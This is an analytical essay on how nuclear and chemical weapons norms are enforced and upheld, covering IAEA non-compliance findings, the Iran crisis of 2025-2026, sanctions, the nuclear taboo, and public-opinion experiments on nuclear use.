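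In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everybody. It came into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state or any country under American nuclear protection. Its supporters agree that acquiring the bomb is wrong, and in that respect they accept the NPT's main norm more completely than the nuclear powers do, but they reject the exemption for the five. Most critics of the NPT still support that norm despite feeling unfairly treated, unlike the challengers in the modern disputes that Zimmermann and colleagues studied. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

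## What happened to states that broke the non-proliferation rules?

Since 1991 the governing board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The consequences varied widely. Romania's new government had itself reported the experiments of its fallen dictator, and faced no penalty. Libya got diplomatic relations and foreign investment. Foreign aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but nobody has attacked North Korea, which now has nuclear weapons. The penalty seems to have depended less on the breach than on who the violator's friends were and whether it already had a bomb when others decided to act.

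### From inspection to penalty

A non-nuclear member of the NPT declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors verify the declaration by weighing material, checking cameras and seals, and taking swabs that can pick up microscopic uranium particles. If they find uranium where the government has declared none, they ask for an explanation. The agency's director general reports unsatisfactory answers to the 35-country Board of Governors.

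The IAEA's Board of Governors decides by majority, and no member has a veto. Its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Inspectors had linked three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Neither finding means that Iran was building a bomb. Safeguards require a state to account for its nuclear material and give inspectors access, so a government can break them without a current weapons programme. Inspectors can also miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq in the 1980s.

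The IAEA's Board of Governors has some discretion over what it calls a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. South Korea's cooperation after it confessed was a good reason for leniency, but its alliance with the United States may also have influenced the decision.

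After a finding of non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. In a joint statement in September 2026, Britain, France, Germany and the United States called this duty mandatory (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They also listed successive meetings at which the Board had put off the report to give Iran time to change course. The Board reported Iran fifteen months after the finding, by which time the United States and Israel had attacked the country in two separate wars.

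The Security Council can order economic sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter and authorise force under Article 42. Either step needs nine of the fifteen votes, and fails if China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States votes against it. Any one of these five can therefore protect a violator from Council action, whatever the inspectors have found. Governments can still act outside the UN by cutting off their own trade and aid, or by bombing. The Charter allows force without the Council's permission only in self-defence, and most international lawyers doubt that this covers an attack on a weapon that does not yet exist.

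Diplomats once found a way to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its enrichment of uranium. Under the accompanying Council resolution, any participant in the deal could complain of serious non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

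The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so the proposal failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September and included an arms embargo, restrictions on missile development, asset freezes and travel bans.

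### The cases compared

| State | Breach | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme inside the NPT | Israeli air strike in 1981; UN economic sanctions from 1990, first imposed over Kuwait; supervised dismantling; invasion in 2003 | Programme ended in the 1990s; government overthrown |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium; left the NPT in 2003; six nuclear tests | UN economic sanctions from 2006 | Nuclear-armed |
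| Libya | Secret enrichment programme inside the NPT | Long economic sanctions, mainly over terrorism | Gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Syria | Undeclared reactor | Israeli air strike in 2007; no action by the Council | No known programme since |
| Iran | Undeclared material and activities; access refused | UN economic sanctions from 2006, lifted under the 2015 deal and restored in 2025; air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known weapon; uranium stock unverified |
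| India | None under the NPT, which it never joined; tests in 1974 and 1998 | Export restrictions; brief economic sanctions after 1998 | Nuclear-armed |
| Pakistan | None under the NPT, which it never joined; tests in 1998 | American aid cuts, repeatedly reversed | Nuclear-armed |
| Israel | None under the NPT, which it never joined; unacknowledged arsenal | No comparable penalty | Nuclear-armed |

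Enforcement worked in Iraq, but under conditions that rarely occur. Iraq had just lost the 1991 war over Kuwait, and the Security Council made nuclear disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors discovered a large programme they had missed on routine visits, and dismantled it over the following years. Economic sanctions remained in place and impoverished the population. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without the Council's authorisation, partly to remove a nuclear programme that no longer existed. After this, other governments could reasonably doubt that compliance would protect them.

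Libya announced in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Some observers concluded that the war had frightened Muammar Gaddafi into it. Knopf, who teaches non-proliferation at the Middlebury Institute, gives more weight to economic sanctions and diplomatic engagement, and thinks the invasion at most sped up a decision already under way. The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance in 2004 but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the UN Security Council for information only. This leniency made sense because it could encourage other governments to confess. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's nuclear bargain as a trick to disarm the country before invading it.

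North Korea's case shows how late formal enforcement can come. In the early 1990s, inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the Board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and new power plants. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the case to the Council again, but the Council imposed no penalties.

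The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. From then until 2017 the Council voted unanimously for harsher measures, eventually banning coal exports and capping oil imports, but it was trying to take away a weapon that North Korea already had. Cirincione (2005), in *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, had complained that a state could use the treaty's right to peaceful technology to come close to building a weapon and then leave the treaty without penalty. North Korea did roughly that, although it also cheated while still a member.

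India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not bind them. Yet when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council unanimously condemned the tests in resolution 1172. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, treats this reaction as evidence that the expectation of non-proliferation extends beyond the treaty's members. That seems right, but few governments were willing to give up much to uphold it. The United States dropped most of its economic sanctions in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Two decades earlier, it had similarly cut aid to Pakistan over uranium enrichment in April 1979, then offered far more after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Cirincione writes that Washington routinely put other strategic and economic aims ahead of preventing proliferation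 in its relations with Pakistan, Israel and Iraq.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran responded to the finding of 12 June 2025 the same day by saying it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined what became a twelve-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working.

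Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the bombing (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). They also do not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the war began.

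Later in 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled it in November after the Board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The campaign struck command posts, air defences, airfields and missile sites, and fighting was still flaring up in September.

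Meanwhile, the Board kept to its procedure. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution regretting that Iran had remedied nothing in a year. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China then joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association judges in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Russian and Chinese vetoes make action by the Council unlikely.

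In November the only Iranian site that inspectors could visit was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss wider monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was debating whether to leave the NPT. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported on 23 November that the chairman of the parliament's national security committee had said members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on one. Iran was then still a member of the treaty but in formal non-compliance, and inspectors could not see its most sensitive material.

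The strikes did more physical damage to Iran's enrichment programme than any resolution had. But they also left nobody outside Iran able to locate with confidence the uranium stock that inspectors could previously measure. Whether the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb overall depends on how much of the uranium survived and whether the attacks made Iran's leaders want a weapon more.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies bombed inspected facilities, disrupted verification and then used the disruption "as a pretext" for a resolution (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026)). His complaint is partly fair, because the missing access is now a large part of the case against Iran. But the original finding came before the first war and concerned years of unexplained uranium traces.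 According to a Western statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi has also told the Board that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

Foreign powers attacked Iraq, Libya and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but have not attacked North Korea, which does. A government considering its own weapon may conclude that having one would protect it from attack, and that belief could influence its decision even if it is wrong. The comparison is slightly too simple, because North Korea's artillery could devastate Seoul long before the country had a nuclear weapon, and this threat already counted heavily against an American strike in 1994.

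### Sanctions without monitors

Economic sanctions depend on someone checking whether companies and governments obey them. The Security Council usually sets up a committee of its members and a small panel of experts, who trace ships, front companies and bank accounts and publish what they find. A panel of this kind monitored the sanctions on North Korea from 2009. In March 2024 thirteen Council members voted to renew its mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force. Russia had voted for them, but by 2024 it was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating that trade.

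In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. Its first report, in May 2025, documented military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can collect and publish evidence much as the panel did, but it has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its partners, so governments that dislike its conclusions can more easily dismiss them as one-sided.

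The restored sanctions on Iran have the same weakness. Shortly before they returned, a Russian diplomat denied in the Council that any "snapback", or automatic return of sanctions, had happened or would happen (RFE/RL, 2025). The Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu said at the time that he would judge the snapback's success by whether Western governments recreated a panel of experts. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend such a panel. Eleven members agreed and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Russia argued that the Council's authority over the matter had expired in October 2025, while Britain maintains that six resolutions are back in force.

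The snapback mechanism therefore allowed sanctions to be restored despite the veto, but the Council's decision on who would monitor them could still be vetoed. Blocking the monitors is also less damaging to a government than openly defending a violator. Russia can still say that it opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, and ordinary trade with Iran or North Korea does not require a Council vote.

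### Threatened sanctions and imposed ones

Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that a credible threat of economic sanctions deters leaders who depend on American trade, aid or protection from starting a nuclear programme. Those who start one anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions rarely change their minds. Sanctions therefore look ineffective when judged only by cases such as North Korea and Iran, whose governments had already ignored the threat.

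Suppose that 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions stops 14 of the 15 before they begin. The remaining one misjudges how the United States will respond, starts a programme, and gives it up when sanctions are imposed. The 5 independent governments continue despite sanctions. Someone who studies only imposed sanctions will find one success in six cases, although American policy has stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

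Miller tests the argument with a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made aid cut-offs much more likely for countries trading in sensitive nuclear technology. If Miller is right, dependence on the United States should have discouraged new programmes mainly after that change. The statistical results support this, and he finds that most of the regimes that have pursued the bomb since then have been insulated and inward-looking. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the threat was credible, and both backed down under American pressure.

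The before-and-after comparison is useful because American allies were protected in both periods, so protection alone can't explain the difference. But other things also changed in the 1970s. Many more states joined the NPT, and exporters tightened their controls after India's 1974 test. Etel Solingen's theory that governments dependent on foreign trade avoid nuclear programmes also predicts that the remaining pursuers will be inward-looking, and it doesn't treat American threats as the main cause. Miller's evidence probably shows that the threat mattered more than its visible failures suggest, but it doesn't settle how much of the restraint the threat caused.

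His argument also implies that punishing North Korea may be worthwhile even if it never disarms, because other governments are watching. Those governments also saw Washington forgive Pakistan. If they come to expect exemptions for useful allies, or sanctions that Russia and China ignore, the threat of sanctions will be less likely to deter them from starting a weapons program.

In Miller's account, leaders follow the logic of consequences throughout and need not think that nuclear weapons are improper. A norm can still help get violators punished, because a government that gives up trade over another state's breach is often doing so to uphold a rule that benefits everyone.

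### Six obstacles to enforcement

Knopf identifies six obstacles to enforcing nuclear norms, one of which is the difficulty of getting governments to make the sacrifices that enforcement requires. Everyone benefits when a violator stops, but each government would prefer the others to make those sacrifices. A country that gives up cheap Iranian oil bears its own loss, while its neighbours share the benefit. Differences in power are another obstacle, because weak states have few ways of punishing strong ones. Non-nuclear members of the NPT can accuse the five recognised nuclear powers of neglecting disarmament, but they can't impose UN sanctions on countries that hold vetoes. Governments also weigh enforcement against other interests, as the United States did with Pakistan.

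These three problems occur throughout world politics. Knopf adds three that are specific to nuclear weapons and the rules about them. One is that some states never joined the treaties, so it is unclear whether it is fair to punish them for breaking rules they never agreed to.

The norms can also conflict. An American nuclear guarantee may keep an ally from wanting its own bomb, but it gives the United States a reason to keep its arsenal. The treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology can also conflict with enforcement. In 2010 Brazil and Lebanon both cited that right when they declined to support further economic sanctions on Iran.

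The last obstacle is the difficulty of retaliating in kind. When one country raises tariffs, its trading partners can raise theirs, and the fear of this helps keep tariffs low. If Japan and South Korea answered North Korea's bomb by building their own, they would punish North Korea but defeat the purpose of the non-proliferation regime. Enforcers have to use other means, such as economic sanctions, isolation or conventional force, and each has a record of failures.

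Knopf nevertheless thinks some enforcement is possible, because support for nuclear norms remains widespread. Libya is his best example of economic sanctions combined with diplomacy, although Gaddafi secretly kept some chemical weapons. He also accepts that force can occasionally work, as Israel's 2007 strike seems to have ended Syria's nuclear ambitions, at least for a time. But Syria had only one reactor, still under construction, and no trained enrichment industry to rebuild from, so we can learn little from it about a country like Iran, whose engineers have decades of experience.

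Support from a few particular governments may also matter more than widespread support. In February 2006 Russia and China voted with the Western powers to report Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed within the year. In September 2026 a comfortable majority of the Board again voted to report Iran, but it could do very little more without Russia and China.

### Does violation kill a norm?

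A breach does not necessarily weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2019), in *Norms under Challenge*, suggest four indicators of how robust a norm is: whether governments still affirm it, how third parties react to violations, how far states comply, and whether they have built it into their laws and procedures. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium adds that repeated breaches may erode a norm if nobody reacts.

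The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons still looks strong on compliance and implementation. Almost every country belongs to the NPT, the great majority accept inspections, and only one member has left in more than fifty years. Iran still affirms the norm in public, insisting that its programme is peaceful and blaming its enemies for the interrupted inspections. Such statements are easy to make, and the debate in Iran's parliament suggests that some politicians there no longer think them worth making.

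The reactions of third parties have changed more. Russia and China now oppose penalties they once supported. They say the referral and the sanctions lack a legal basis, but neither argues that Iran is entitled to a bomb. So far, they are disputing how the norm is applied. Zimmermann and colleagues found that such disputes can become attacks on the norm itself when challengers think the institutions are unfair. Iran can point out that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the NPT, bombed facilities that were under inspection.

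Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, propose studying norm clusters, the collections of related but distinct norms at the centre of a regime, instead of one norm at a time. The NPT's cluster includes going without nuclear weapons, working towards disarmament and sharing peaceful nuclear technology. They argue that a cluster can be resilient even when one of its norms is under heavy attack, especially if the norms fit together well and states have embedded them in institutions and law. For instance, a government that has lost hope of disarmament may stay in the treaty and press its complaints there because it still wants its neighbour's reactors inspected.

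They compare the disarmament norm, which belongs to this cluster, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no regime around it, and conclude that resilient structures help the norms inside them last. The two norms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cluster. But it does seem to fit the events of February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and there was no inspectorate or regular conference whose members had to decide whether this was a breach.

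Clustering can also let a dispute over one norm block agreement on the others, as happened at the NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026. Members must agree by consensus on a single final document that covers every issue. After four weeks the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his eight-page draft forward because he knew it lacked consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports his view that a very important reason was paragraph 15, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

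This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime".

Analysts disagree about how broad the divisions are. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees all three conferences as deadlocked over a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Viet's account partly supports her, since he said that more than one section of the draft was in difficulty. If she is right, keeping Iran or Ukraine off the agenda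 would not have produced agreement.

The failed conference is weaker evidence about the norm against acquiring the bomb than Viet's language suggests. Members repeatedly expressed general support for the treaty. Iran is already bound, as a non-nuclear member, not to make nuclear weapons, so the fight over paragraph 15 was about singling it out and about who else deserved blame. The treaty's obligations also continue without a final document. But members lost the chance to say together what counts as a violation and what they expect a violator to do, which they have failed to do since 2010.

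An Iranian withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be far more serious because it would end Iran's inspection agreement, the main legal ground for sending inspectors back. Russia and China would then have to show whether they object to an Iranian bomb or only to the methods the United States and its allies have used to prevent one.

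## Do weapons norms hold back the most powerful states?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using one, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan, although none of their opponents had the bomb. In these wars the strong states restrained themselves, even though nobody could have enforced a penalty on them for using nuclear weapons, whereas in most of the non-proliferation cases a strong state was pressing a weaker one to go without them.

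### Eisenhower and Korea

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo. In her account, revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a belief that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from other weapons and that using even a small one is unacceptable. Some leaders come to share this belief, and others fear how people who do would react.

Korea is one of her main cases. When President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the war was deadlocked, and his administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of research on non-use, summarises her explanation. Many officials thought the weapons would work against Chinese forces, but worry about the public response at home and abroad kept Eisenhower from using them. One American official wrote that atomic and conventional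 bombing might achieve identical military results, but "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different".

The American decision not to use atomic weapons in the Korean War is fairly good evidence for a norm, because the United States had the weapons, officials saw an advantage in using them, and neither North Korea nor China could respond in kind. But the Soviet Union, China's ally, had tested its own bomb in 1949 and might have struck American bases in Japan. American generals also doubted that Korea offered many suitable targets, and they wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war in Europe. Nor did officials consider the bomb unthinkable, since in May 1953 the National Security Council endorsed plans to use atomic weapons if the truce talks failed. The armistice in July made those plans unnecessary.

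Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the public's special horror of atomic weapons as an obstacle and hoped to wear it down. The norm still restrained the strongest state in the world, but only because its leaders expected voters and allies to object. In Rublee's terms, this is social conformity rather than persuasion.

T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a tradition. Governments treat nuclear weapons as different out of habit, and they expect serious consequences if anyone breaks it. A tradition fits Eisenhower's contingency plans better than a taboo does. Harald Müller, who studies arms control, insists that a real taboo allows no exceptions, and every nuclear power plans for circumstances in which it would use its weapons. Tannenwald's position is less absolute than the word "taboo" suggests. She and Richard Price wrote in 1996 that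 such taboos are still in dispute and that states only sometimes follow them without thinking.

Deterrence is the main rival explanation. It easily accounts for restraint between Washington and Moscow, since each could destroy the other. Its supporters add that in wars against countries without the bomb, a nuclear-armed ally might retaliate, or using the weapon once would encourage others to use it later. The second reason partly overlaps with a norm, because a nuclear strike sets a dangerous precedent only if people regard the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as important. Reid Pauly, who studied American war games played between 1958 and 1972, found that officials worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers.

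### What Americans tell pollsters

If leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons because they fear the public, the public has to object to their use. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether it does by asking Americans about a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda. Support rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were more likely than conventional ones to destroy the target. Those who opposed the strike mostly feared a precedent that might one day lead to nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion was weak and driven mainly by the logic of consequences.

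In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then recreated the American choice of 1945. Polls had shown approval of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings falling from 85 per cent in 1945 to about 46 per cent in 2015, but nobody had asked Americans to face a similar choice today. In July 2015 a representative sample read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the death toll of Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and stalls. The president can push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American lives, or deliberately kill civilians in the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

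Different groups read different versions of the attack on Mashhad. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), 67 per cent preferred a conventional attack killing 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. For a nuclear attack, 55.6 per cent preferred it when it killed the same number and 47.7 per cent when it killed two million. In each nuclear version, about 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered the strike, even if it was not their own choice. The best-known result, which Sagan gave to Stanford News for *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), is that 60 per cent would approve of killing two million Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers. That figure measures willingness to back the president, including among people who did not prefer the strike themselves.

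These numbers are hard to reconcile with a taboo, but they show some aversion to the weapon itself. With the death toll held at 100,000, support fell 11 points when the attack was nuclear. It fell only another 8 points when the toll rose to two million. The comparison is rough because each group had its own sampling error, but respondents seem to have cared about the type of weapon at least as much as about 1.9 million additional deaths.

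Some respondents also wanted revenge. In one version of the survey, they could choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal, while 40.3 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. The strike was not needed to save American soldiers, so preference for it is as hard to explain by military usefulness as by the nuclear taboo.

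Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran part of the Iran experiment with 2,500 Americans. They describe the attack as saturation bombing, so their results bear more on the protection of civilians than on the nuclear taboo. When respondents had to lean towards either the strike or the ground war, 57 per cent leaned towards the strike, compared with 46 per cent in a group first asked whether attacking civilians is wrong. A third group could say in their own words what they would do as president, and only 34 per cent chose the strike. Nearly half of this group rejected both options and proposed withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets, according to the researchers' *Americans to Trump* (OpenGlobalRights).

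People who knew the law were also less likely to choose the strike. About 80 per cent knew that targeting civilians is illegal, and 45 per cent of them chose the strike, compared with 72 per cent of those who got the law wrong. People who know the laws of war may differ in other ways, so this gap is weaker evidence than the effect of the ethics question. Sagan and Valentino held to their view in a published exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and again called Americans' commitment to sparing civilians "shallow".

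The two teams disagree more about which question resembles a real crisis than about the data. A president will usually have more than two options, which favours the open question. But advisers may present a decision as a choice between two bad courses and leave out the law. Montgomery's summary, quoted by UMass Amherst, is that "norms matter when they are invoked", which means that somebody has to raise them at the right moment. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) also found, in *Breaking Bad?*, that people who have just stated a preference about a war crime in a survey then understand the legal rules less well.

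The newest experiment found much stronger resistance to nuclear weapons. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about attacks on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of attacks, which varied randomly in weapon, chance of success (95 or 65 per cent) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). The death toll had the largest effect on support. With deaths and effectiveness held constant, respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had the better chance of success, 76 per cent still chose the non-nuclear one.

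That is nearly the opposite of what Press and colleagues reported ten years earlier. Allison and colleagues think the results differ partly because their respondents had a wider choice of weapons. The imaginary enemies in their survey were also nuclear powers, so some respondents may simply have feared retaliation. The sample came from volunteers on an online panel, and the researchers do not claim it fully represents the country.

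Surveys in other countries have had mixed results. Goddard and Larkin report that French, British and Israeli respondents resembled Americans in later studies, while Russians opposed even a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area. A survey of voters can show only what a leader might have to fear from them, not what the leader thinks is proper.

### More precise nuclear weapons

Goddard and Larkin object more generally that these experiments leave out contestation. The researchers treat a norm as a fixed constraint and try to measure its strength. But people hold several norms that can conflict, such as a duty to defend their country and a duty to spare foreign civilians, and politicians argue about which one applies. Someone who approves of a nuclear strike in self-defence may have weighed two moral claims and chosen one. Researchers who record only the final answer will count that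 person as evidence that norms are weak.

Goddard and Larkin's example is the low-yield, precisely guided nuclear bomb. The warhead on an American Minuteman III missile has a yield of 300 kilotons, and half of these warheads would land within about 120 to 200 metres of the target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons and may land within five metres. By one estimate, a Minuteman attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people, whereas an attack with more precise weapons might kill as few as 700. The lower figure assumes explosions in the air, which produce less fallout. They stress that any nuclear weapon used on a city would still cause great destruction.

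They show that each common explanation of non-use gives a different forecast for a world with such weapons.

| Why states hold back | Expected effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation would be catastrophic | Use becomes more likely, because a limited strike may provoke a limited reply |
| Threats of nuclear retaliation are believable | Use becomes less likely, because a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe |
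| All nuclear weapons are taboo | Little change |
| Nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely, because the moral objection weakens |
| People argue over which norm applies | Uncertain; it depends on who wins the argument |

Disarmament campaigners' humanitarian argument can also be used to justify building more precise weapons. The movement behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons calls them the most inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever made. Supporters of precise weapons can accept this description of older weapons and offer more accurate ones as the humane alternative. When American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that morality was a reason to build more accurate nuclear weapons. If enough people came to agree, they might draw the main moral line between precise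 and imprecise weapons instead of between nuclear and conventional ones.

Goddard and Larkin cite a precedent from Simon Pratt's research on the norm against assassination. Once drones could kill one person from a great distance, American officials could describe such killings as self-defence that spared bystanders, and "targeted killing" became an ordinary policy. This case shows that a technical change can help a powerful state argue its way around a norm. But drones gave the United States a frequent use for the new argument, and no government has yet had occasion to test such an argument with a small nuclear bomb. The theory also fits almost any outcome, as Goddard and Larkin partly concede when they call the link between norms and outcomes indeterminate. They suggest studying that link through war games in which researchers could watch officials argue.

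### Poison gas

After the First World War there was also a dispute about humane weapons, in which defenders of gas pointed out that it killed fewer people than high explosive. They lost, and in 1925 governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, though many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Price's account of the ban on gas focuses on the stigma that gas inherited from poison.

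In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle. Hermann Ochsner, a German general, wrote afterwards that Hitler held back chiefly because he feared gas attacks on Germany, as Allison and colleagues note. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China support his account, because both used it against armies that could not retaliate in kind. Germany also murdered people with gas in its camps, so it was hardly observing a taboo when it did not use gas on enemy soldiers.

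Fear of retaliation doesn't explain everything, though, because Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and they did. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that a rule is easier to keep when everybody can recognise a breach. "No gas" is such a rule, but limits on bombing were harder to follow because of the way aircraft operated, and the early restraint in bombing collapsed. So the stigma against gas may have helped by setting a clear limit, even if fear of retaliation made enemies keep to it.

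The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession as well as use. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia and the United States both joined. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stocks, and the United States announced the same in 2023. No other weapons ban has led major powers to destroy so much. But both countries also had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang have found that states seeking weapons of mass destruction for deterrence lose much of their interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones.

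Syria tested how far governments would go to defend the ban. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia brokered a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But chemical attacks continued. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government. The convention's members then voted to let the OPCW identify culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

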